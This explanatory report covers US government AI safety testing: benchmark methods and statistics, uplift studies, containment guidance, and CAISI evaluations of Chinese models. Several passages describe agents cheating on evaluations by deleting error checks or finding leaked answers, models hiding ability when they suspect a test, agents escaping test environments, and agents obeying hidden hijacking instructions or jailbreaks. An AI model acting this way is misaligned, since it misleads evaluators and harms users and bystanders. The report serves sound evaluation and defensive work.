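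This objection is much weaker for viruses than for opinions. People with opposite politics can accept a laboratory test of whether a mutation helps a virus spread, but no such test can settle whether a pamphlet is extremist. NIST's companion document nevertheless names "extremism" and CBRN information in the same sentence as things to look for in training data, and leaves developers to define both.

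## What makes a safety test sound

A developer that filters its training data may still leave dangerous knowledge in a model, so somebody also has to test the finished model. A safety test is sound if its result is good evidence about the danger its designers meant to measure. Many tests fall short. For example, a model can do badly because the testers worded their questions poorly, or do well because it found the answers in a file they forgot to delete.

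The institute has published several documents on these problems since the start of 2026, some jointly with other parts of NIST. They deal mostly with how to run a test and interpret the result.

### Four ways to look for danger

Suppose a city wants to know whether a new chatbot would help an amateur break into the computers that run its water supply. Testers could use a benchmark, a red-team exercise, an uplift study or monitoring after release.

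A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as 100 questions about security flaws in the devices that control pumps. Testers can run it cheaply on every new model. But it measures the model alone. A high score shows that the model has knowledge an attacker could use, though an amateur might not know what to ask or how to act on the answers. A low score is reassuring only if the questions cover what an attacker needs and the testers tried hard to get good answers.

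In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. They might tell the chatbot that they work for the water company and have locked themselves out. One successful attempt proves that the safeguards can fail, but 50 failed attempts show only that these testers didn't find a way in with the time and skill they had.

An uplift study measures how much the model adds to what people can already do. Researchers could give 100 computing students the chatbot and the internet, give another 100 only the internet, and ask both groups to break into a practice copy of the water system. This comes closest to answering the city's question, but it needs a lot of people. If 18 students succeed with the chatbot and 12 without it, the difference is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 16, so the chatbot might not help or might more than double the success rate. Researchers would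 need roughly 1,100 students in each group to reduce the uncertainty to about three points either way.

Monitoring after release means watching what users do with the model and how it behaves. It can reveal misuse that no tester thought of, but possibly only after someone has used the model to attack, for example, a water company. It also misses whatever the monitoring software doesn't recognise, and the developer of an open-weight model can't watch the copies that other people run.

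NIST's ARIA programme combines some of these methods. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA uses model testing to check whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming to look for malicious uses, and field testing to see how the system behaves with users in realistic settings. Combining such different evidence into one measure is difficult. In its report on the pilot, NIST said it was still developing ways to carry the uncertainty in each measurement through to the final result.

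The institute's guidance on monitoring and uplift is at an early stage. NIST describes AI 800-4, on monitoring, as a collection of findings from practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review. It identifies current practices and challenges, so it is closer to a survey than a set of instructions.

The uplift guideline, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), is a first draft from November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. Designing an uplift study involves awkward choices. The usual comparison group has only internet search, but search engines now include chatbots. Researchers can't let volunteers make a real chemical weapon, so they must choose a harmless task that is difficult in the same ways. Results from first-year students may not apply well to a patient criminal with a chemistry degree. If two laboratories make these choices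 differently, their uplift figures won't be comparable, which is a good reason to have a common guideline.

### Running a benchmark well

Benchmarks have the most detailed guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on the subject, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers tests that software can run and score automatically, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

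The institute has also promoted this approach abroad through its international network, which now consists of similar government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a preliminary agreement on automated evaluation, which it said reflected many of the institute's own efforts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published that July, builds on AI 800-2 and gives outside testers more specific advice.

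Testers first have to define what they want to measure in terms they can score, such as "the ability to spot the security flaw in a described pump controller" rather than "knowledge of water systems", which is too vague. When they automate a test, they are tempted to measure whatever software can mark easily. A multiple-choice question about a flaw has one right answer, but deciding whether a plan of attack would work takes judgement. Testers often have another language model do this marking, and the network recommends checking a sample of its marks against human judgement.

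Testers then have to decide how much to help the model show what it can do. A model may appear less capable than it is because it refuses a question, misunderstands it or stops early. Testers can reword the instructions or let the model reason for longer. But if they keep adjusting the instructions until the model does well on a particular set of questions, its score on that set will overstate its ability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for adjustments, and the remainder only for the final score.

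Testers should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a score is hard to interpret without this detail. A test with safeguards on is better evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test with them off shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around its safeguards.

A model's average score can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If a model breaks into a practice system on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The same 10% success rate would be far too low for a hospital that wants a model to order medicines, because the hospital needs the right order every time.

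Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for focusing on what models can do and paying too little attention to how reliably they do it. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. The same agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

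They also note that an average counts all failures equally, although returning an answer in the wrong format is much less serious than deleting a company's database. They therefore want testers to report the worst outcomes and publish transcripts, the full records of what a model did. On a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores could not have shown. NIST's draft already lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice.

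### How uncertain is a score?

A model's score on a benchmark depends partly on chance. The model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and its score also depends on which questions the benchmark's writers happened to choose. The institute and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory addressed this in AI 800-3, published in February 2026.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that document, distinguishes two things a score might estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the whole class of similar questions. A city cares about generalized accuracy because real attackers won't limit themselves to the 100 questions on the test.

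In an invented example, a model answers 100 chemistry questions four times each. It gets 60 right every time, 20 wrong every time, and the other 20 right on two of the four attempts, so its score is 70%.

To find the uncertainty of its score on these 100 questions:

1. Ignore the 80 questions on which the model always got the same result, since its answers to them showed no variation.
2. For each of the other 20, estimate how much the average of four attempts would vary by luck. The success rate is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.083. (The divisor is 3, not 4, because the success rate is itself an estimate from the same four attempts.)
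3. Add up the 20 variances to get 1.67, and divide by 100² because the score averages 100 questions. This gives 0.000167.
4. Take the square root, which is 0.013. The standard error is therefore 1.3 percentage points.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 67.5% to 72.5%.

To find the uncertainty for the wider class of questions:

1. Write down the model's average on each question, which gives sixty 1s, twenty 0.5s and twenty 0s.
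2. Calculate how much these averages vary around 0.7. The variance is 16 ÷ 99, or about 0.162.
3. Divide by 100, the number of questions, and take the square root. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points.
4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 78%.

The second interval is three times as wide because it also allows for luck in the choice of questions. Another 100 questions in the same style might have included 28 that the model always gets wrong. Treating the 400 answers as answers to 400 different questions would give an interval of about 4.5 points either way, which is too wide for the fixed test and too narrow for the wider class.

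Repeating the same questions reduces uncertainty about the model's accuracy on those questions much more than uncertainty about its accuracy on the wider class. With endless attempts, the tester would know the model's accuracy on these 100 questions exactly, but the interval for the wider class would still be about 7.5 points either way. Narrowing it much further would require more questions, and 400 with the same mix of results would halve it to about four points. The network's advice to save 20–30% of the questions for the final score would therefore make that score much less precise for a small benchmark. If the tester saved only 25 of the 100, the interval would grow to about 16 points either way.

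This also affects comparisons between models. A rival that scores 76% might be clearly better on these 100 questions, but its lead might come from a few that happen to suit it. NIST found that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

AI 800-3 also introduces the generalized linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but used by few AI testers. This method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model together. It can often give narrower intervals from the same answers, but it makes more assumptions about the data. NIST tried it on the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks.

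The method also showed that models can get the same average score on two kinds of questions but differ in how consistently they answer them. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or wrong, while their answers to a given logic question varied more. Someone trying to improve the models could look for what the failed table problems have in common, but would learn less from a list of failed logic questions.

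Question writers may not know which questions are hard for a model. On a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty NIST estimated. An expert who sorts weapons questions in a safety test into "basic" and "advanced" may likewise be describing what is hard for a person rather than for a model.

Neither interval in the chemistry example covers every source of error. Both assume that the marking is right, and the wider one treats the 100 questions as a random sample of their class, although benchmark writers usually pick questions by hand. The score might also change if the testers worded the instructions differently. Princeton University researchers say that AI 800-2 warns about this, and they recommend measuring the effect by running the test with several wordings that mean the same thing.

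### Cheating, leaks and suspicion

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing. A model may take a shortcut, have memorized the questions from its training data, or behave differently because it detects signs of a test.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study published by the institute, covers the first problem. An agent can cheat because it has tools. The network refers testers to the study for details and gives examples of shortcuts, such as searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, and disabling the checks that a piece of code is supposed to pass. If the agent deletes the error checks, its program reports no errors and may get full marks.

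Even rare cheating can distort the results of a hard test. If a model honestly solves four tasks out of 100 and cheats on two more, a third of its apparent successes are false. The network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and using language models to search transcripts for cheating. People should then check a sample of what those models flag. Testers shouldn't simply discard the cases of cheating, because an agent that finds an unintended way to get the answers has shown some skill at finding weaknesses, which is relevant if the test is about hacking.

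The error that leaked questions cause depends on what the test is for. If questions about dangerous chemistry get into the training data with their answers, the model may look more capable than it is, and testers may raise a false alarm. If the test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer could train the model to refuse exactly those requests. The model would then pass but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. A false pass is worse because, unlike a false alarm, it usually doesn't lead to more investigation.

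Models can also detect signs that they are being tested. For example, a request to attack "Water Company A" with the password "password" looks like an exercise. The network warns that such cues can change a model's behaviour and are unlikely to be present in real use. If a model writes that it may be in a test, testers should report this with the results. But a model may detect these signs without mentioning them, and how to measure this remains an open research question.

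If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour and low scores are harder to trust than its high scores. A model can pretend not to know how a pump controller works, but unless it cheats, it can't explain the controller correctly without knowing. A test can therefore give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

### Keeping the questions private

NIST's main response to leaks is the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a service launched in July 2026 that grades models on private data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can submit their models for testing, and researchers and other experts can contribute original datasets with tasks attached. NIST will test leading models on those datasets and tell the contributors how the models compare.

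For instance, a hospital might contribute 500 X-rays that have never been online and find out which model reads them best. The hospital wouldn't have to build a testing system, and the developers couldn't have trained on the X-rays.

Private questions also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they haven't seen, and mistakes in benchmarks are common enough to matter. When Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, nearly all the agents turned out to be better at predicting their own success than they had seemed, because the answer key had been wrong in cases where they were right to be confident. Using private questions can also expose them. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer may then be able to keep them.

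The institute has also used private questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with Scale AI, a company that makes tests and testing tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

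Older benchmarks contained openly harmful requests, which are easy for a model to recognise. DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, because the same procedure might help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered correctly about half the time. The best reached about 67%.

More worryingly, the models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could use this finding by teaching a model to consider the risk it has noticed when deciding whether to answer.

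Scale says the benchmark was also meant to show how much a model could help a novice. It can't do this on its own, because it doesn't compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. A novice might fail to follow a correct answer, or might have found the same answer in a library. The 67% figure is also hard to interpret. A wrong answer about a synthesis could ruin a terrorist's experiment, but a model that is right two times in three could be very useful to a chemist who can recognise the mistakes.

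### When the test itself is dangerous

When testers measure how well an AI agent can hack, they often weaken its safeguards to see everything it can do, so they may be running the most dangerous version of the model that will ever exist. If the agent escapes the practice system, it can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

In October 2026 the institute published guidance on this with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's essential computer systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) explained in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially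 relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. Suppose an agent is practising on a copy of a water company's network and finds a forgotten connection to the real one. If it crosses over and changes a setting, that is a control incident. If the testers notice the connection just before the agent uses it, that is a near-miss. But if the agent crosses over because a criminal hid instructions in a web page it was reading, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition even though the harm to the company would be the same.

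Much of the advice concerns preparation. Testers should:

- give an agent access only to what it needs for the task, and tell it clearly what is out of bounds;
- use computers that they can discard afterwards, and stop agents from communicating with each other except through intended channels;
- allow network connections only to approved addresses where possible, through a gateway that they monitor;
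- watch for ways in which the agent could copy the model or run it unobserved;
- build a way to stop the agent quickly, and practise using it.

They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, since finding such mistakes is often the task they are given.

The other practices deal with detecting an incident, keeping evidence, shutting the agent down and strengthening its containment before restarting it. Organisations should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly, though none of this is compulsory. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to set their own criteria for judging an incident's severity. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so for now one company might report an event that another would record as a minor fault.

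Containing an agent during a test can make the test less realistic. Cutting off the internet makes it harder for the agent to cheat or to attack someone outside the test, but real attackers have internet access. A clear list of forbidden actions makes accidents less likely, but it also lets the agent infer that it is probably in a test. Testers could reduce the conflict by building realistic copies of websites and company networks, though this costs more than a simple practice system. NIST said in November that it would explore further resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

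### From a method to a pass mark

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a zero draft on testing proposes a high-level framework because methods are changing too fast for specific technical requirements. The framework would mainly help organisations decide what they need to find out and which method to use.

The framework would also fix the meaning of some terms. Evaluation is the broad term for judging a system against defined criteria, and testing is one way to do it, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot for water engineers might meet a specification that requires answers within two seconds and still fail validation because its answers don't help the engineers.

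NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, from August 2026, also leaves the choice of test to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. This suits a company choosing software for a particular job, but not a regulator who wants to apply the same limit to every developer, because two custom tests may have nothing in common.

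A pass-or-fail test would have to fix the wording of instructions, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the scoring method, so that different laboratories would get nearly the same result. It would also need a rule for when results expire, because an update to the model, or a new tool connected to it, could make last month's test irrelevant.

The pass mark would have to correspond to some level of harm. Princeton University researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets based on how bad a failure would be. Nobody has linked scores on chemistry benchmarks to harm in a similar way, so there is no good reason yet to call 67% on DualChem dangerous or 50% safe. Uplift studies could help establish that link. If amateurs succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks only with models that scored above 60%, a regulator would have some basis for a limit.

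The standard would then need a rule for uncertainty. Suppose a model must score below 75% on a class of dangerous questions. The model in the chemistry example scored 70%, but its interval for the wider class runs from 62% to 78%. If developers must show that their models are safe, the model fails because the interval extends above the limit. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, the model passes because most of the interval is below the limit. With 400 questions and the same mix of results, the interval would run from about 66% to 74%, and the model would pass under either rule. If the standard specifies only the 75% limit, whoever runs the test has to choose the rule.

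A pass mark would also give developers a reason to optimize for the test. Corporate Compliance Insights noted that a NIST draft discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testers would need a steady supply of new private questions, with each set as hard as the last. NIST's method for estimating question difficulty could help by showing whether a change in a model's score came from the model or from the questions.

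A standard for running and reporting tests could come much sooner than a pass mark for models. An auditor can check whether a laboratory asked every question four times, kept its final questions separate and published the correct interval, even if nobody yet knows how dangerous a score of 70% is.

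## What the institute's tests of AI models found

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the institute published reports on eight Chinese AI models. These models generally trailed the best American ones, and the gap was wider in hacking and programming than on exam questions. The institute published no report devoted to an American model in that period, so outsiders learned less about the weaknesses of the leading American models than about those of the Chinese ones.

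### The 2024 tests with Britain

The institute's first published results came from tests of American models in late 2024. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Testers also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases with well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

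Far stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are out of date. But NIST's list of the institute's news contains no later report devoted to a single American model. The list omits at least one report, on a Chinese model, but it would be odd for NIST to leave out a full report on a leading American model.

### Six reports on Chinese models

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main result |
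|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, security, harmful requests, political content | Behind the best American models on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, political content | Best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and programming |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, security, harmful requests | Similar to an American model released six months earlier |
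| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with Britain) | Hacking | Well below the leading models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Strongest open-weight model for hacking |

These are all open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, CAISI can run the model on its own servers without asking for permission.

### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

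Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That was fair for hacking and programming but not for academic knowledge. In scores that CAISI published three months later, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on both sets of school mathematics problems.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one message might tell the agent to send her password to a stranger. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails,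 ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI's announcement gives the twelvefold ratio but not the underlying rates. The ratio would be the same for an increase from 1% to 12% as for one from 5% to 60%. A company might tolerate a 12% rate for a minor task but could hardly use a model with a 60% rate for anything. The jailbreak results are easier to interpret. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

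CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to iHLS, a website on security technology, the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and results were similar in English and Chinese. By contrast, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these figures with the DeepSeek ones because it had added questions before testing Kimi.

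The political test measures agreement with the Chinese government's claims, not political accuracy in general. A model that repeated false claims by Russia or the United States could still get a perfect score. CAISI tests this way because the administration asked it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' models. The result is still useful, for example, to a publisher that wants a chatbot to answer children's questions about Taiwan.

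### How CAISI estimates a lag

By April 2026, DeepSeek had released V4 Pro and reported that it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. To get this figure, CAISI treats models like students who have taken the same exams:

1. It collects the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.
2. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task, choosing the values that best fit the results. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.
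3. It converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.
4. It plots the models by release date and fits one straight line through the models that led the American field and another through those that led the Chinese one. The lag is how much earlier the American line reached a given height.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

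The method compresses each model's abilities into one number, and V4 Pro's abilities were very uneven.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
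| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by at least 14 points on three. The eight-month lag would therefore have mattered little to someone who needed help with mathematics, while a software company might have noticed a much larger difference than DeepSeek's own figures implied. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, and different weights would produce a different estimate of the lag.

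DeepSeek had a reason to publish flattering benchmarks, while CAISI has the opposite incentive because the department it belongs to wants American AI to dominate. In response to this concern, CAISI points out that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It therefore couldn't drop tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have designed a set that happens to favour American models.

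PortBench is the most open to this suspicion, because CAISI built it and keeps its tasks private. But the gap doesn't depend on PortBench. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the abstract puzzles, which were written by a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. The 14-point gap in hacking is weaker evidence, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the hacking puzzles.

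The lag also covers only publicly available models. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than eight months. The figure is also not a forecast that China will reach today's American level in eight months, since either country's rate of progress could change.

V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessor. It was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was the only American model with adequate scores and a similar price per token. CAISI compared the two only on tasks that both solved, so the results leave out what buyers pay for failed attempts.

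### GLM-5.2 under the microscope

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the recent reports and lets readers check how fair the comparisons are. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

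One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, and it earns points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

CAISI ran these ability tests under fairly similar conditions. It turned off the safeguards, such as filters, that OpenAI and Anthropic normally put around their models. GLM-5.2 had none when CAISI ran it. Every model kept the refusal behavior it had learned in training. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores, so a badly configured copy is unlikely to explain the gap. It used a prompt from Z.ai that raised mathematics scores by 5–10%.

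In the tests of security and harmful requests, conditions were less alike across models. CAISI turned the extra safeguards back on for the American models, while GLM-5.2 still had none. The results therefore show which system was safer overall, but not which underlying model was safer. If GLM-5.2 answered more questions about dangerous biology, the cause might have been its training, the missing filter or both.

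CAISI chose these versions because they are the ones people would use. A business that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter unless it adds one, and most people can't turn off the American filters. This reasoning is good for a business that plans to run the model itself, but it applies less to someone who uses Z.ai's online service, which CAISI didn't test and acknowledges might give different results. Testing the American models a second time without their filters would have shown how much of the difference came from the filters.

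Even under these conditions, GLM-5.2 did better than the DeepSeek results might have suggested. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak.

But it never refused to build an exploit when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated criminal purpose. A criminal could simply leave out his motive. Companies also build exploits to test their own software, so refusing every time would block legitimate work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help. A benchmark that counts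 only harmful answers would give those American models full credit for refusing.

Outsiders can't check most of the safety questions because CAISI keeps the hijacking scenarios, the 30 hacking requests and the biology questions private. CAISI describes the tests in general terms, but an outsider would need a sample of the questions and answers to judge whether the questions are realistic. With only 30 hacking requests, one badly worded request would move a score by more than three percentage points. The biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right, so a long, useless answer counts against the model.

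The main hacking tests are public, so others can repeat them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and also placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. This supports CAISI's estimate, though the two institutes work closely together. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in programming and agent abilities, for as little as a quarter of the cost. On CAISI's private PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tasks may be revealing a weakness that familiar benchmarks miss, but nobody outside CAISI can yet confirm that.

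### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The British and American institutes worked together again in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model and covered only hacking.

One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from the first foothold to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access. They also listed the simulation's limitations: nobody defended the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers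 had made sure that a way through existed.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and neither report explains the change. A difference of two or three points between models in different reports therefore means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

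Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In an assessment on September 17, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Other testers broadly agreed. Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put it six or seven months behind the best closed models.

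There is less agreement about how carefully GLM-5.3 behaves. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and say the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its test is no substitute for an independent one. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, which doesn't sell a rival chatbot, also caught the model breaking instructions.

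### The missing reports on American models

American models appear in these reports as points of comparison. By CAISI's figures in the GLM-5.2 report, the American model Claude Mythos Preview was the best in the comparison at building exploits, and almost three times as good as GLM-5.2. Because the report is about GLM-5.2, it doesn't examine what a determined attacker could get out of Mythos Preview or how that model's safeguards might fail.

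CAISI concentrates on Chinese models because the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them, while its instructions on American models emphasise working with the developers. American companies also keep the weights of their best models private, so the institute needs their cooperation to test these models thoroughly.

But lack of access can't be the whole explanation. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with safeguards turned off, and the companies must have arranged this, since the public can't do it. CAISI evidently had enough access to write at least a short report on what these models could do. A report that described particular weaknesses might help attackers, but a score on a public benchmark or the number of successful jailbreaks would reveal very little.

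The gap makes comparisons less informative even for readers interested only in China. If CAISI published the same safeguard tables for every leading model, readers could see whether Chinese developers were unusually careless or whether most open-weight models had the same faults. CAISI included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, but its July 2026 report compares GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed American models and other Chinese models.

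### What the tests changed

The best-documented effects are fixes American companies made after private testing. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Testers who combined the flaws with a hijacking attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that work by the American and British institutes had led it to redesign some of its defences against jailbreaks. Both accounts come from the companies, which can choose what to reveal, but they describe specific problems and fixes.

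There is no comparable evidence for Chinese developers. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and said it had added systems to screen risky requests. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2's safeguards a month earlier, which may have influenced the decision, but Z.ai would have had reasons to worry about a much better hacking model anyway. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after the weights did, so it can't have caused the delay.

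It is also hard to find a buyer who rejected a model because of these reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. A small company warned about hijacking may still be unwilling to pay several times more for another model, particularly if it only needs one to sort customer reviews.

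The reports have more clearly influenced political argument. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 think-tank report on the dangers of Chinese AI, repeated the finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack. By then the finding was nine months old and concerned a model that DeepSeek had already replaced. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

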